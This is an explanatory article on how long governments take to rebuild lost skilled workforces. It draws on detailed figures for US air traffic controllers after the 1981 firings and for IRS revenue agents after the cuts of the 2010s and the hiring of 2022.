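# How long it takes to rebuild a skilled public workforce after it is lost

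## What it means to lose and rebuild a skilled public workforce

A skilled public workforce is a group of people who do work for the government that takes years to learn, such as controlling air traffic, auditing a large company's taxes or designing a nuclear warhead. Governments have several times lost most of such a workforce to mass dismissals, budget cuts, gaps in orders, purges or killings, and then had to rebuild it.

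The public workforce here includes contractors' employees if the state is the only customer for their work. A welder on a nuclear submarine, for example, works for a company, but when the state stops ordering submarines, no other buyer keeps the welder in practice. Nuclear power is a borderline case because private utilities order some of the stations, while the state licenses them and employs the regulators.

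Rebuilding a skilled workforce can take far longer than training a new worker. In August 1981 President Reagan fired more than 10,000 striking air traffic controllers employed by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998) reports that a new controller then needed about three years on average to qualify at one of the regional centres that handle traffic between airports. It dates the FAA's rebuilding of the workforce from late 1981 to mid-1992, more than ten years. Whether a gap of that size is normal is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what people count.

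### Four measures of recovery

Recovery time is the time an institution needs to regain what it lost. The figure means little without a statement of what came back, and there are four candidates:

- Service: the public gets roughly what it got before, for instance as many flights.
- Headcount: the institution employs as many people in the job as before.
- Proficient staff: as many people as before have reached full proficiency, the point at which a worker may do the whole job unsupervised. A certificate, licence or grade usually marks it. For US controllers the grade was full performance level (FPL), which meant certification on every position in an area. The FAA now uses the term "certified professional controller".
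- Hardest work: the institution can again do its most difficult or newest tasks, such as handling the busiest airspace or designing a new submarine instead of repeating an old one.

After 1981 these measures recovered at different times. The FAA lifted its last special limits on traffic in December 1983, according to *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986), testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Headcount was back to its old level by September 1990, but GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) found that the number of fully certified controllers was still about 2,400 below its old level at that date, with several more years to go. For the hardest work, the FAA had replaced only 57 of the 243 fully certified controllers it lost at its New York centre by autumn 1985. An official could have used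 sound figures to say that the recovery took two years, that it took nine, or that it was still unfinished in 1991.

Service can return before the workforce is rebuilt because managers can restore it without training anyone. Nav Canada, the non-profit body that runs Canada's air navigation, had more than 2,100 controllers in November 2026, about 170 short of its target. Yet delays from staffing limits and airspace bottlenecks had fallen by 85 per cent in a year, according to its chief executive in CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026). Nav Canada had rehired more than 50 retired controllers on contract, paid incentives for high-demand shifts and restricted time off in peak periods. A restored service may also offer less than the old one. In McLure's survey of five facilities around New York, a third of the controllers said they often declined pilots' requests for traffic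 advisories, an extra service that controllers provide when they have time.

Headcount, apparently the simplest measure, depends heavily on who counts as a controller. The FAA reported 14,803 controllers for September 1986. In *FAA's Definition of Its Controller Work Force Should Be Revised* (1987), GAO objected that about a tenth of them were assistants with purely clerical duties, and that the total also included academy trainees, about 40 per cent of whom would not finish their initial training. The FAA left out nearly 2,000 supervisors and traffic coordinators who directed aircraft part of the time. GAO's own count was 14,400, which is close to the FAA's total but covers a rather different group of people.

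The claim that headcount had recovered by 1990 also compares totals that count different groups. GAO's total of 17,200 for that year includes 2,204 first-line supervisors, while the pre-strike total of 16,200 includes none. Without the supervisors, the 1990 total is about 15,000, so the FAA was still about 1,200 people below its pre-strike level.

An institution can return to its former size and still be too small if demand has grown. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (October 1991) compared the controller workforce with the FAA's updated staffing standards instead of the pre-strike level, and found it about 700 controllers below a goal of 18,300. More recently, GAO counted 13,164 controllers at the end of fiscal 2025, about 6 per cent fewer than in 2015, while flights rose by about 10 per cent between 2015 and 2024. An institution can also lower its target, as the FAA did after the strike, when it judged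 that it had employed more controllers than it needed and set out to rebuild a smaller workforce.

### The stages of rebuilding

Rebuilding a skilled workforce for any job requires recruiting, vetting, classroom training, supervised work and certification, followed by years of experience. Air traffic control is a useful example because the FAA kept records of nearly every step.

Recruiting is harder after a large loss than in ordinary years. Before 1981, the FAA drew most of its candidates from former military controllers and people who knew a controller personally. Those sources were too small afterward, so it turned to the general public. By Broach's count, applicants took the aptitude test more than 400,000 times for about 25,000 places at the FAA's academy.

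Vetting (medical examinations, background checks and security clearance) can take a large share of the total time without building any skills. In 1988 the FAA took 18 months on average to hire an entry-level air traffic controller, then cut this to about six weeks by redesigning the process. Long waits have since returned for some applicants. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported a GAO finding that the further psychological evaluations required of some candidates had taken more than two years on average.

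Classroom training at the academy lasted only weeks in the years after the strike. Students learned the rules and then applied them to simulated traffic, with one instructor per student. The course screened students as much as it taught them, since those who scored too low lost the job.

Supervised work takes up most of the training time. Krakowski (2008), testifying to Congress for the FAA in *Air Traffic Control Facility Staffing*, explained that trainees direct live traffic while a fully certified controller watches and instructs. Trainees then earn certification one position at a time, so a half-trained controller can already do some of the work alone. Much of what they learn is specific to one facility. According to the FAA (2026), roughly 4,000 US controllers were in training in April 2026, and about 1,000 of them had already held full certification at another facility and were learning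 a new one.

Certification marks a minimum level of skill, and workers keep improving with experience after they reach it. According to McLure, controllers took four to five years to reach full performance level before the strike. Afterwards, the government waived the minimum time required in each grade, and controllers could qualify in about half as long. Newly qualified controllers then had the same authority as their predecessors but fewer years of practice.

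Some of what people learn through practice is tacit knowledge, which they acquire by doing the work and through contact with practitioners, and cannot fully write down. A manual can set out the rules for keeping two aircraft apart, but it is a poor guide to noticing early which two will need attention. If the last practitioners leave before anyone has worked beside them, some of this knowledge may be lost.

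Time to proficiency is the time one recruit needs from the first day of employment to full proficiency, so it excludes hiring and later experience. Published figures often use a different starting point. The range of two to six years that AIN took from GAO runs from application to full certification, so it is not directly comparable with the three years of the 1980s. The starting point also affects the opening comparison. Adding the 18 months that hiring took in 1988 to three years of training gives four and a half years for one person, compared with more than ten for the workforce. This reduces the ratio between the two from more than three to a little over two.

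### Yield, capacity and the reserve

Three quantities help to explain the part that remains. Training yield is the share of people starting training who reach full proficiency. Training capacity is the number of recruits the institution can train at once with its available instructors, classrooms and live work. The reserve of former staff consists of people who once did the job and whom the institution could recall and retrain.

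An imaginary dam inspectorate has 100 inspectors and loses 80 of them overnight. The job takes three years to learn. Of the 20 who remain, ten must keep inspecting dams and ten can teach two trainees each. Half of the trainees fail or leave, so after three years there are ten new inspectors and 30 in total. Half of the inspectors continue to teach, so the total reaches 45 in year six, 67 in year nine and about 100 in year twelve. Recovery takes twelve years even though no inspector retires or resigns. Money for extra recruits would not have helped in the early years, because nobody was free to teach them.

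A higher qualification rate or more teachers would have helped. If three-quarters of trainees had qualified instead of half, the inspectorate would have been back to strength in nine years. Ten retired inspectors who came back only to teach would have had the same effect. The inspectorate would have grown from 20 to 40 in three years, to 70 in six, and past 100 by year nine.

Real yields can be lower than the example assumes. Almost 28,000 people entered the FAA academy's screening programme between the strike and 1992, and Krakowski reported that 57 per cent passed. About 72 per cent of graduates at the regional centres and 84 per cent of those at airport facilities went on to full certification. Multiplying the pass and certification rates gives overall yields of 41 and 48 per cent, so the FAA had to start more than two recruits for each controller it gained. These figures understate the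 yield somewhat, because many who failed at a demanding facility later qualified at an easier one.

An institution that takes in more recruits than it can teach probably loses some who would otherwise have qualified. In a chapter of the volume that Broach edited, Carol Manning compared the 701 trainees who entered the system in 1980 with the 3,416 who entered in 1982 and found that the 1982 group had faced a shortage of instructors and laboratory space. At the regional centres, 63 to 66 per cent of the academy classes of 1982 to 1984 reached full certification, against 80 to 83 per cent of the classes of 1989 to 1991. Manning thought it likely that the later trainees had received more attention from their instructors, but she could not prove it because the FAA had changed its selection and curriculum in the same years.

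A reserve can supply workers, as in Canada, or teachers, as in 2007, when more than 100 retired US controllers joined some 200 already working as contract instructors. But a reserve can also go unused. The controllers fired in 1981 were the obvious people to recall, but GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) reported that the serving workforce opposed taking them back. When President Clinton let them apply in 1993, they submitted more than 5,000 applications in about six weeks, but the FAA was hiring only about 100 controllers a year.

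An institution that has too few practitioners and no usable reserve has to borrow practitioners from another country, service or firm to teach its first new cohort.

### Four ways of losing a workforce

How an institution loses its staff affects what it has left to rebuild with. In a sudden dismissal, most of the staff leave at once, but the equipment, the manuals, a core of practitioners and the demand for the service remain. The firing of the US air traffic controllers is an example. It was partly political, but the government was responding to a strike and wanted the same work done in the same way the next morning.

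In slow attrition, staff retire or resign at ordinary rates and the employer replaces too few of them, so the loss has no specific date. This happened with the tax auditors of the US Internal Revenue Service. Such an agency has to hire many people just to keep its staffing level. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026-2028* reports that the agency took on 2,028 trainees in fiscal 2025 and lost 1,460 people from all causes, including failures in training, so almost three-quarters of its hiring went to replace losses. Slow attrition is also the most likely way for an AI-run function to lose its human staff. An AI-run function is a public service in which AI systems carry out the routine decisions and operations, and few or no people are able to do that work.

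When work pauses, people may keep their jobs and even their certificates but lose practice at the hardest tasks. Examples include American nuclear weapons designers after explosive testing ended, British submarine designers and builders after the gap of the 1990s, and engineers and welders in countries that stopped building nuclear power stations. Headcount is a poor guide in these cases because the ability to do the hardest work matters most.

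Violent or political removal happens when a government expels officials for their allegiance or background, or kills them. Germany, Iraq and Turkey all purged their civil services. Purged officials are still alive and trained, so the government could rehire them, but it has declared them unfit to serve and must decide how many to take back. Cambodia did not have this choice in 1979, because Khmer Rouge rule had left hardly any trained officials to bring back or to teach new ones.

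## US air traffic control after the firings of 1981

On 3 August 1981 most of the FAA's air traffic controllers, represented by the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), went on strike for better pay and conditions. Federal employees had no right to strike. President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return and fired those who did not. A 1982 inquiry for the FAA attributed the walkout partly to low morale and to supervisors whom the controllers found autocratic. In Broach's volume, Richard Thompson notes that the controllers who stayed at work had much the same complaints as the strikers, only milder. The FAA therefore had to rebuild around discontented staff, and it put its recruits into the same workplace.

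### Counting the loss

Accounts differ on how many controllers the FAA lost. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, examined the system in August and September 1981. Its report, *Air Traffic Control System*, gives about 11,400 strikers in a workforce of 17,272. Broach gives 10,438, the source of the usual figure of about 10,400 fired. Some controllers presumably walked out and then returned before the deadline, which could explain the difference of about 1,000, but neither work reconciles the counts. McLure gives a smaller workforce of 16,200. The FAA lost about two-thirds of its controllers, whether the share is calculated from the NTSB's figures or from Broach's and McLure's.

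The FAA had 4,669 operational controllers left. Subtracting the NTSB's count of strikers from its count of all controllers leaves nearly 5,900, so "operational" probably excludes some people who were on the payroll but not directing traffic.

The loss was proportionally larger among fully certified controllers (FPLs), who could do the whole job. McLure reported 13,200 of them just before the strike and about 3,400 after it, a fall of three-quarters. This count matters most for rebuilding because a trainee may direct live traffic only while a fully certified controller watches. Before the strike, the FAA had more than four fully certified controllers for every trainee. After it, the FAA had to train thousands of people with about 3,400 potential instructors, who also had to keep aircraft apart.

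### Keeping the traffic moving

The FAA first reduced the workload through special restrictions, which cut traffic by about 20 per cent, according to McLure. The NTSB put the system's capacity at 75 to 83 per cent of the airlines' earlier schedule.

The FAA then found other people to do the remaining work. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* (August 1981) counted some 3,000 supervisors and 2,000 non-striking or non-union controllers at work in the towers and radar centres, while about 500 military controllers studied civilian procedures. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the strike, puts the number of military controllers at 900. Time's 2,000 is less than half of the 4,669 operational controllers in other accounts, so the two figures evidently cover different groups. The FAA had promoted its supervisors from the controllers' ranks, so it had a reserve of former controllers who could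 start at once.

Four years after the firings, the FAA still relied on supervisors and overtime to help direct traffic. In 1985 GAO surveyed the country's 74 busiest facilities, and McLure's testimony draws on five of them around New York. Supervisors there still spent almost 40 per cent of their time directing traffic, and more than 60 per cent of them believed that this hindered their own work. Controllers at the New York centre worked about 54,000 hours of overtime in fiscal 1985, or about 200 hours each. The FAA had also created the post of air traffic assistant, and by September 1985 about 1,500 assistants were doing clerical tasks that controllers would otherwise have done.

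FAA policy limited controllers to two hours at a radar position without a break or a change, but 69 per cent of the controllers in the New York survey reported working two hours or more without one in peak periods. Supervisors judged that 181 of their 473 controllers had to handle too much traffic, while facility managers put the number at four.

Because the FAA gave priority to controllers, it had a critical shortage of maintenance technicians, according to GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues*. Even with more overtime, some facilities could not provide both adequate coverage and qualified instructors.

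Sources disagree on whether air traffic control became less safe with fewer controllers. NTSB concluded in 1981 that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure, though it also wrote to the agency that October about fatigue from long hours and heavy workloads (NTSB, 1981). *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace* found that operational errors, in which a controller lets aircraft come closer than the rules allow, were less frequent relative to traffic volume after the strike than before it. That comparison ends in July 1982, when special limits on traffic were still in force, and it depends on facilities having reported their errors. In a follow-up study in 1983, NTSB raised concerns about how the FAA reported and investigated such errors. GAO's full report of March 1986 took the view that safety had diminished since the strike, although most of the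 people who answered its questionnaires rated the system's overall safety as adequate to excellent.

### From the aptitude test to certification

The FAA could start training quickly because it already had a list of qualified applicants and a course for them. According to *The 1981 Sooners*, an article in an FAA magazine, the agency called 144 trainees from that list to its academy. One of them, a National Guard helicopter pilot, had waited two years for a place.

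In the early 1970s about 41 per cent of trainees dropped out at their facilities, typically two or three years into the job. In 1976 the FAA introduced a pass-or-fail course at its academy, which moved most of the failures into the first few months, and losses at the facilities fell to 8 per cent. The course took in 8,262 people in the five and a half years before the strike and 13,533 in the four years after it. The FAA did not have to change the course's structure to take the additional trainees.

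Many people applied, but good candidates were hard to find. Time reported that 1,763 people signed up in New York City in the first five hours. But few newcomers knew the work. Before the strike, 70 per cent of academy entrants had some experience of aviation or air traffic control. Broach's figures show that share falling to 35 per cent in 1981–85 and 21 per cent in 1986–92. The FAA hired full-time recruiters and advertised to the general public, not always effectively. One early notice showed an airliner taking off, printed in red ink, and some readers thought the aircraft was in trouble. At first the agency sent the academy a few people who had scored only 70, the lowest passing mark, on the aptitude test. By the late 1980s it could require scores of 85 to 95.

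The test cost about $20 a person, compared with about $10,000 for initial training at the academy. It predicted academy results fairly well but was a poor guide to who would qualify at a facility two or three years later. The FAA could therefore screen a very large number of applicants cheaply, but it still had to train people for years to find out which of them could do the job.

The table uses the counts in Broach's volume for people recruited from 1981 to 1992. It includes certifications through June 1995. Each percentage has its own denominator.

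| Stage | Number | Share, and of what |
|---|---|---|
| Aptitude tests taken | over 400,000 | Counts tests, and some people took more than one |
| Applicants selected on their test scores | 25,277 | About 6% of tests taken |
| Entrants to the academy's screening course, by any route | 27,925 | Base for the overall yield |
| Academy graduates | about 16,000 | 57% of entrants |
| Certified at their first regional centre | 6,163 | 71.6% of 8,610 graduates assigned to centres |
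| Certified at their first airport facility | 5,378 | 83.8% of 6,417 graduates assigned to airport facilities |
| Certified, both kinds of facility | 11,541 | 41% of entrants |

The overall training yield of 41 per cent is a minimum. It counts as losses several hundred graduates who left for reasons unrelated to their performance, whereas the certification rates of 71.6 and 83.8 per cent exclude them. The yield also leaves out about 1,200 trainees who moved to a different airport facility before they qualified. If all of them certified there, the yield would rise to 46 per cent.

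The regional centres did much worse in the first years. Between August 1981 and September 1985, 52 per cent of entrants passed the academy course for centres, compared with 67 per cent before the strike. Of the graduates who went to centres, 65.7 per cent certified. Multiplying the two rates gives 34 per cent, so the FAA had to enrol about three people for each centre controller it gained. For airport facilities, the rates were 68 and 79 per cent, or 54 per cent combined. Pamela Della Rocco, who wrote the chapter on the academy, thought that the smaller share of former military controllers might have lowered the pass rates.

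Trainees who failed also took a long time to do so. Among centre trainees from the 1981–85 courses, those who failed outright did so an average of 1.2 years after the academy, and those who moved to an airport facility left after 2.2 years. Instructors were spending scarce time on people who would never qualify at that site. Poor placement added to the problem. GAO found that 42 per cent of the academy's lowest-scoring graduates in fiscal 1986 and 1987 had gone to the busiest facilities, where low scorers were failing. They were sent there partly because those facilities had so many vacancies.

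Hiring added more time because background checks and special medical reviews could each take several months. A reform cut the average wait from 18 months to about six weeks, but only after about half of the recruits had entered the academy, and backlogs still delayed many later applicants. To avoid the wait, the FAA also hired about 600 military controllers in 1988, when the armed forces were shrinking. It hired them one grade above the usual entry level and sent them straight to facilities, without the aptitude test or the academy course.

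### When each measure recovered

Service recovered first. The FAA lifted the last special limits on traffic in December 1983, 28 months after the firings, but kept flow control, a national system for holding back departures that it had used since 1970. A recruit who entered the academy in autumn 1981 and took the average three years to qualify at a centre would still have been in training, so the restored service depended heavily on the remaining staff and their overtime.

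By September 1985 the FAA had about 12,500 controllers. This met its target, because it had lowered the target from the 16,200 it employed before the strike. It also wanted 75 per cent of controllers at each facility to be fully certified, or about 9,400 nationally, but it had only 8,300. That was about 1,100 short of its own standard and 4,900 fewer than the 13,200 fully certified controllers it had in July 1981.

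Progress then slowed. The number of fully certified controllers had risen by about 4,900 in the four years after the strike. Over the next five years it rose by only 2,500, to 10,800 in September 1990, according to GAO's *Limited Success Rebuilding Staff and Finalizing Aging Aircraft Plan*. At that pace, closing the remaining gap of 2,400 would have taken almost five more years.

Several causes probably contributed. The FAA took in fewer trainees each year after the first rush, and the number varied with the budget. GAO put the training failure rate at 45 per cent and its cost at more than $13 million a year. Experienced controllers were also reaching retirement. The FAA had planned for 14 per cent of those eligible to retire, but in the New York survey 78 per cent of the controllers who were eligible, or would be within two years, said they would retire.

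In 1989 GAO reported that controllers' views of their workload and overtime had changed little since 1985. In 1991 it told Congress that the FAA had still not met its goals for the number and distribution of fully certified controllers.

The FAA stopped hiring controllers from the general public on 21 February 1992. Broach's volume dates the end of the recovery to mid-1992 in one place and mid-1995 in another. The later date fits the number of proficient staff better, because the last recruits needed about three years to qualify. About 14,400 controllers were working in mid-1995, and nearly all were probably fully certified, since the FAA had hired only about 100 a year for some time. That would put proficient staff close to the old figure of 13,200 almost 14 years after the firings. Total headcount was still about 11 per cent below McLure's pre-strike figure, but the FAA had less work to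 cover because contractors now ran some of the quieter towers.

Training a controller took three years. Service recovered in less time than that, but the number of proficient staff took 12 to 15 years to recover, or between four and five training periods. The staffing recovery was slow partly by choice, because the agency lowered its target instead of trying to restore its old numbers as soon as possible.

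### Slow recovery at the New York centre

Recovery varied widely between facilities. The New York centre had 344 fully certified controllers in July 1981 and lost 243 of them. By September 1985 it had replaced 57, or 23 per cent of those lost, while the country as a whole had replaced half of its losses. At Teterboro, a small New Jersey airport whose tower had no radar, the number of fully certified controllers had risen from 14 to 16.

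Managers at the New York centre estimated that 59 per cent of the academy graduates sent there failed or left. Few experienced controllers wanted to replace them. When the FAA invited controllers to transfer to seven badly understaffed centres, about 500 offered to move, but only 30 were interested in New York. Of the centre's 44 first-line supervisors, 26 could already retire and 21 expected to do so within two years. McLure pointed out that replacing them with fully certified controllers would worsen the shortage on the radar positions. Traffic at the centre had meanwhile grown by 14 per cent since 1981.

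Demanding work does not explain all of this. The New York TRACON, the radar room that handles aircraft approaching and leaving the area's airports, lost 105 of its 124 fully certified controllers, a larger share than the centre, but replaced 68 of them in the same four years, which was better than the national average. Managers there put the failure rate at only 17 per cent. The busiest airport facilities took most of their trainees from controllers who had already qualified elsewhere, which may account for much of the difference. It also means that such a facility could recover partly by depleting the facilities that had trained its new staff.

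Some busy sites were short of staff before the strike. In 1981 GAO described a staffing problem at Chicago's O'Hare airport, which the FAA was already trying to fix with new recruitment and training programmes. In June 1989 the FAA began a five-year project that offered experienced controllers extra pay to move to the busiest facilities or stay there. After almost two years, GAO judged that the project had had limited success.

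### The controllers the FAA did not take back

The controllers the FAA had fired were the fastest source of qualified staff. About 500 of them won their jobs back on appeal between August 1981 and January 1985, and their retraining is a rare measure of how quickly former staff can return to a skilled job.

The figures come from GAO's 1986 survey on rehiring. Congress was then considering a bill, H.R. 4003, that would have let the FAA rehire some of the fired controllers. GAO sent questionnaires to about 3,050 controllers, supervisors and staff, and to the managers of the 74 largest facilities. It also drew a sample of 800 fired controllers and sent questionnaires to the roughly 475 for whom it had a working address. Of those who received a questionnaire, 83 per cent replied.

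The 47 reinstated controllers in the sample reported taking an average of 4.1 months to recertify. Facility managers, who had data on 142 people, put the average at 6.1 months. New hires since the strike had taken about three years to certify, roughly six to nine times as long. Retraining may have needed even less time than these averages suggest. One man took nine months to recertify but spent only 160 hours in on-the-job training, and he blamed the delay on the lack of an organised programme at his facility.

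The managers' average leaves out 19 reinstated controllers who did not requalify. GAO could not determine whether they had failed, quit or moved elsewhere. Even if all 19 failed, 88 per cent of the managers' group requalified, about twice the rate for new recruits.

These results call for some caution because the reinstated controllers had won appeals and may not have been typical of everyone the FAA fired. They had also been away for at most three and a half years, and the 47 who reported their own times had stayed in the agency afterwards. Still, they recertified faster than most colleagues would have predicted. Half of the serving workforce thought a fired controller would need ten months or more to recertify on every position, while the fired controllers themselves estimated three months.

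In September 1985 the FAA was about 1,100 fully certified controllers short of its own goal. By a rough calculation, it could have filled the gap by taking back about 1,200 of the 10,400 people it had fired, assuming a success rate of 88 per cent and that they took the places of trainees. Facilities would have needed instructors to retrain them, but for months instead of years.

Five years after the strike, 94 per cent of the fired controllers who answered a survey had a moderate to strong interest in returning. More than 95 per cent had jobs, but 70 per cent were earning less than they would have at the FAA. Only about 4 per cent were working as controllers, most often for the armed forces.

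The fired controllers' willingness to return depended on where they would work. Eighty-one per cent would still have returned without back pay, and 74 per cent without seniority for the years away. Only 43 per cent would have returned if they could choose the region but not the facility, and 23 per cent if they had no say in the posting. Yet 74 per cent of the serving staff who answered a question about conditions wanted the FAA to send any rehired controllers where it needed them most. A recall on those terms might have done less for the New York centre than for the country as a whole.

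About 60 per cent of the serving workforce opposed rehiring any of the fired controllers, as did 85 per cent of facility managers. Over 90 per cent of the opponents gave the same four reasons:

- It would hurt morale.
- There would be bad feeling between strikers and non-strikers.
- There was no fair way to choose whom to take back.
- The strikers had passed up their chance to return within the two days of grace.

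Only 20 per cent of the opponents gave safety as a major reason, and fewer than 10 per cent of the workforce thought the reinstated controllers at their own facility had harmed safety.

People hired after the strike were more likely to oppose rehiring the fired controllers (69 per cent) than those who had worked through it (57 per cent). The newcomers may have feared for their own prospects, since rehired controllers would have competed with them for instructors and time on live traffic. Of the staff who answered the question about conditions, 82 per cent wanted protection for trainees' opportunities. People who considered staffing inadequate were less likely to oppose rehiring (45 per cent) than those who considered it adequate (74 per cent).

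The damage to morale seems to have faded. About half of the controllers said reinstatements had hurt morale when they happened, but only 30 per cent said they still did. Opposition to a wider recall changed less. A Roper poll in December 1981 found 58 per cent of the non-striking controllers against it, and GAO found almost the same share five years later.

President Clinton ended the ban on rehiring the fired controllers on 12 August 1993, almost 18 months after the FAA had closed general recruitment. The agency then received applications equal to nearly half the number of controllers it had fired, but 12 years after the firings it had almost no need for the applicants.

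### The retirement wave

The FAA replaced most of its controllers within about ten years, so their retirements also fell close together. It could not hire anyone aged 31 or older, so the new workforce was young and close in age. In April 1996, 88 per cent of its 14,569 controllers had joined after the strike and 63 per cent were in their thirties.

In Broach's volume, David Schroeder and colleagues projected when these people would reach 56, the age at which they assumed controllers became eligible to retire. The eligible share of the 1996 workforce would rise from about 3 per cent in 2000 to 17 per cent in 2009 and 54 per cent in 2016. They also cited GAO's 1997 projections that annual retirements would grow from 198 that year to 299 in 2003 and more than 600 in 2009. GAO thought the FAA's forecasts for the first few years were too high, though a decade earlier, in New York, it had warned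 that the agency was expecting too few retirements.

The FAA's hiring pattern made the wave of retirements harder to manage. The agency had almost stopped recruiting after the rush of the 1980s, so it had few controllers younger than the post-strike group. In the late 1990s it estimated that it would need about 500 new controllers a year, and it began hiring before vacancies appeared so that replacements would be ready in time. Schroeder and colleagues expected this training to coincide with the arrival of new computer systems that existing controllers would also have to learn. They were especially concerned about facilities that were already hard to staff, which might not have enough people to handle normal traffic and teach at the same time. They concluded that each facility would need its own plan for training new controllers and retraining existing ones.

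## Tax auditors at the US Internal Revenue Service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has lost a large share of its auditors twice since 2010. The first loss took about ten years, as Congress cut the budget and the agency replaced too few of the people who left. The IRS then hired thousands of staff with money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, but it lost about a third of its revenue agents in 2025.

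Revenue agents are the auditors who handle complicated tax returns. They check what a business or person reported against their financial records. Revenue officers collect tax that the IRS already knows is due. Unlike a shortage of air traffic controllers, which delays flights within hours, a shortage of revenue agents may cause no visible trouble for years, because only an audit would have uncovered the unpaid tax.

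### How a revenue agent learns the job

The most detailed official account of the training dates from a hiring surge in the late 1980s. GAO (1990) described a 26-month programme in four phases. New agents spent about 20 weeks in the classroom and 41 weeks auditing real returns under coaches, who each looked after three trainees. They spent the remaining year working on their own cases between phases.

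The pattern has changed little. *The IRS Needs to Leverage the Most Effective Training for Revenue Agents* (2023), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, describes the course in the division for small businesses and the self-employed. Recruits take four classes: two on individual returns, one on corporations, and one on partnerships and similar entities. They also practise on real returns during the course. By March 2023, all 604 agents the division had hired in fiscal 2021 (which began in October 2020) had finished, but only 59 of the 460 hired in fiscal 2022 had done so. That fits a course of roughly two years. Kirkpatrick Partners (2024), a consultancy promoting its own training method, describes a version with one year of blended instruction followed by an apprenticeship with an experienced agent.

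The end of the course is the nearest equivalent to a controller's certification, so reaching proficiency takes a little over two years. The hardest work takes longer to learn. The IRS ranks its agents by federal pay grade, and in the 1980s a recruit could reach grade 11 before finishing the course, while grade 13 agents did the largest corporate audits. Even grade 13 agents need retraining when they change specialism. In 2020 the IRS commissioner told the Treasury that experienced agents at that grade who audited businesses would need three to four months to learn to handle a complex individual return.

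The IRS can shorten training by hiring people who already know tax law. Its division for large businesses hired 442 agents between October 2020 and March 2023, and 349 of them entered at senior grades (13 or 14). Counts by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) suggest that everyone who entered at those grades in fiscal 2021 had finished the division's shorter course by March 2023, while none of that year's 59 junior recruits had finished their training. But the shorter course leaves gaps. Three of the five recent recruits TIGTA interviewed said they would benefit from training in individual returns, which the division had assumed they did not need.

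### What teaching costs in lost audits

Experienced agents teach the new ones, which takes them away from auditing. The IRS hired about 7,300 agents between July 1986 and September 1988. GAO followed 1,103 of them in five district offices and asked their instructors and coaches what work they would have been doing if they had not been teaching.

By June 1989 the teachers had spent 502,448 hours on these recruits, or about 455 hours per recruit. They would otherwise have spent 361,187 of those hours, or about 327 per recruit, on audits. The final totals were higher, since only 179 recruits had completed all four phases by then. Another 669 were still in training and 255 had left, so at most 77 per cent could complete the training. That maximum is still far above the roughly 41 per cent that the FAA achieved with its controllers.

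GAO also estimated how much tax the teachers would have found if they had been auditing instead. Dividing its revenue estimates by the lost audit hours gives about $1,100 of additional tax and penalties per hour for a grade 11 agent, $1,600 for grade 12 and $4,900 for grade 13. The amounts rise with grade partly because senior agents audit taxpayers with more money at stake. Grade 13 agents accounted for 28 per cent of the lost hours but 58 per cent of the lost revenue. District officials said they preferred to use grades 11 and 12 as teachers but had so many recruits that they needed grade 13s too.

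The total loss for the five districts reached about $840 million by June 1989, and GAO expected it to rise to $980 million. IRS researchers estimated that training for 1,000 additional staff-years would cost $527 million, about half of what GAO's method would give. They left out audits of large corporations because they reasoned that a team could cover for a missing member, but one district told GAO that those audits had run up to six months late. The extra agents would bring in more than they had cost from the third year by the IRS's figures and from the fourth by GAO's.

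The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, later reached a similar figure, expecting new staff to start bringing in audit revenue about 30 months after joining, according to Federal News Network's *IRS could raise $200B in revenue, double its workforce*. Much of that delay comes from the audits themselves, since a moderately complex one takes about 24 months to resolve, including appeals and litigation.

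A gap in hiring makes the next round of training more expensive. Chicago's district did not expand its audit staff between 1981 and 1986. By then its experienced agents had moved up to higher grades, and most of its grade 11 agents were too new to teach. Grade 13 agents therefore gave up half of the audit hours that Chicago lost to training, and those hours accounted for three-quarters of the lost revenue. Of the 210 agents the district had hired, five were fully trained by June 1989.

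The IRS planned to use contractors as teachers and asked Congress for $7.5 million to pay them. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1992) found that the agency had used them less than expected.

### The decline of the 2010s

The IRS had 13,879 revenue agents in fiscal 2010, according to agency data cited in *IRS budget cuts let wealthy tax cheats get away*, an article by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank. The number fell by 40 per cent between 2011 and 2020 (The Washington Times, 2023). Meanwhile, Congress cut the agency's annual appropriation by 19 per cent after inflation, and its total staff shrank by 20 per cent, according to Holtzblatt's *Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The IRS therefore lost revenue agents about twice as fast as staff overall.

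Audits became much rarer, especially for the rich. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internal Revenue Service’s Enforcement Budget and Tax Compliance* reports that the IRS audited 8.4 per cent of people with incomes of $1 million or more in fiscal 2010 and 2.4 per cent in fiscal 2019. Over the same period, the audit rate for the very largest corporations fell from 98 per cent to 50 per cent. The additional tax that audits produced fell from $63 billion in 2010 to $32 billion in 2018, in 2023 dollars, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *IRS staffing cuts will reduce revenues driving deficits higher*.

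Yet the IRS collected $59.4 billion from enforcement in fiscal 2018, more than in any earlier year (Schliep 2019, *IRS Collected Record $59B Enforcement Revenue, TIGTA Says*). An official who judged the agency by that figure would have concluded that it could manage with fewer auditors.

### Slow hiring after 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act gave the IRS about $79 billion to spend over a decade, including $45.6 billion for enforcement, although later laws cut the total to about $26 billion. Hiring lagged far behind the funding. The IRS planned to hire 3,833 revenue agents in fiscal 2023, but in the first half of that year its two main audit divisions hired 34 and lost 302.

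TIGTA attributed the delay mostly to administrative problems. The personnel office was busy hiring clerical staff to clear a backlog of tax returns. The Office of Personnel Management had also found that the IRS broke its own rules on promotions, so the Treasury stopped the IRS from hiring revenue agents until it had dealt with the findings. When recruiting resumed, too few suitable people applied. Government Executive's *Applications for revenue-generating IRS jobs are ‘far below’ agency goals* (2024) reported a general shortage of candidates with the right experience for the specialist posts.

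Hiring then accelerated, and the agency's combined staff for audits and collection grew from 20,098 at the end of fiscal 2023 to 27,217 a year later. Even before this growth, the IRS was taking experienced agents off their audits to teach recruits, as it had in the 1980s, according to The Washington Times (2023).

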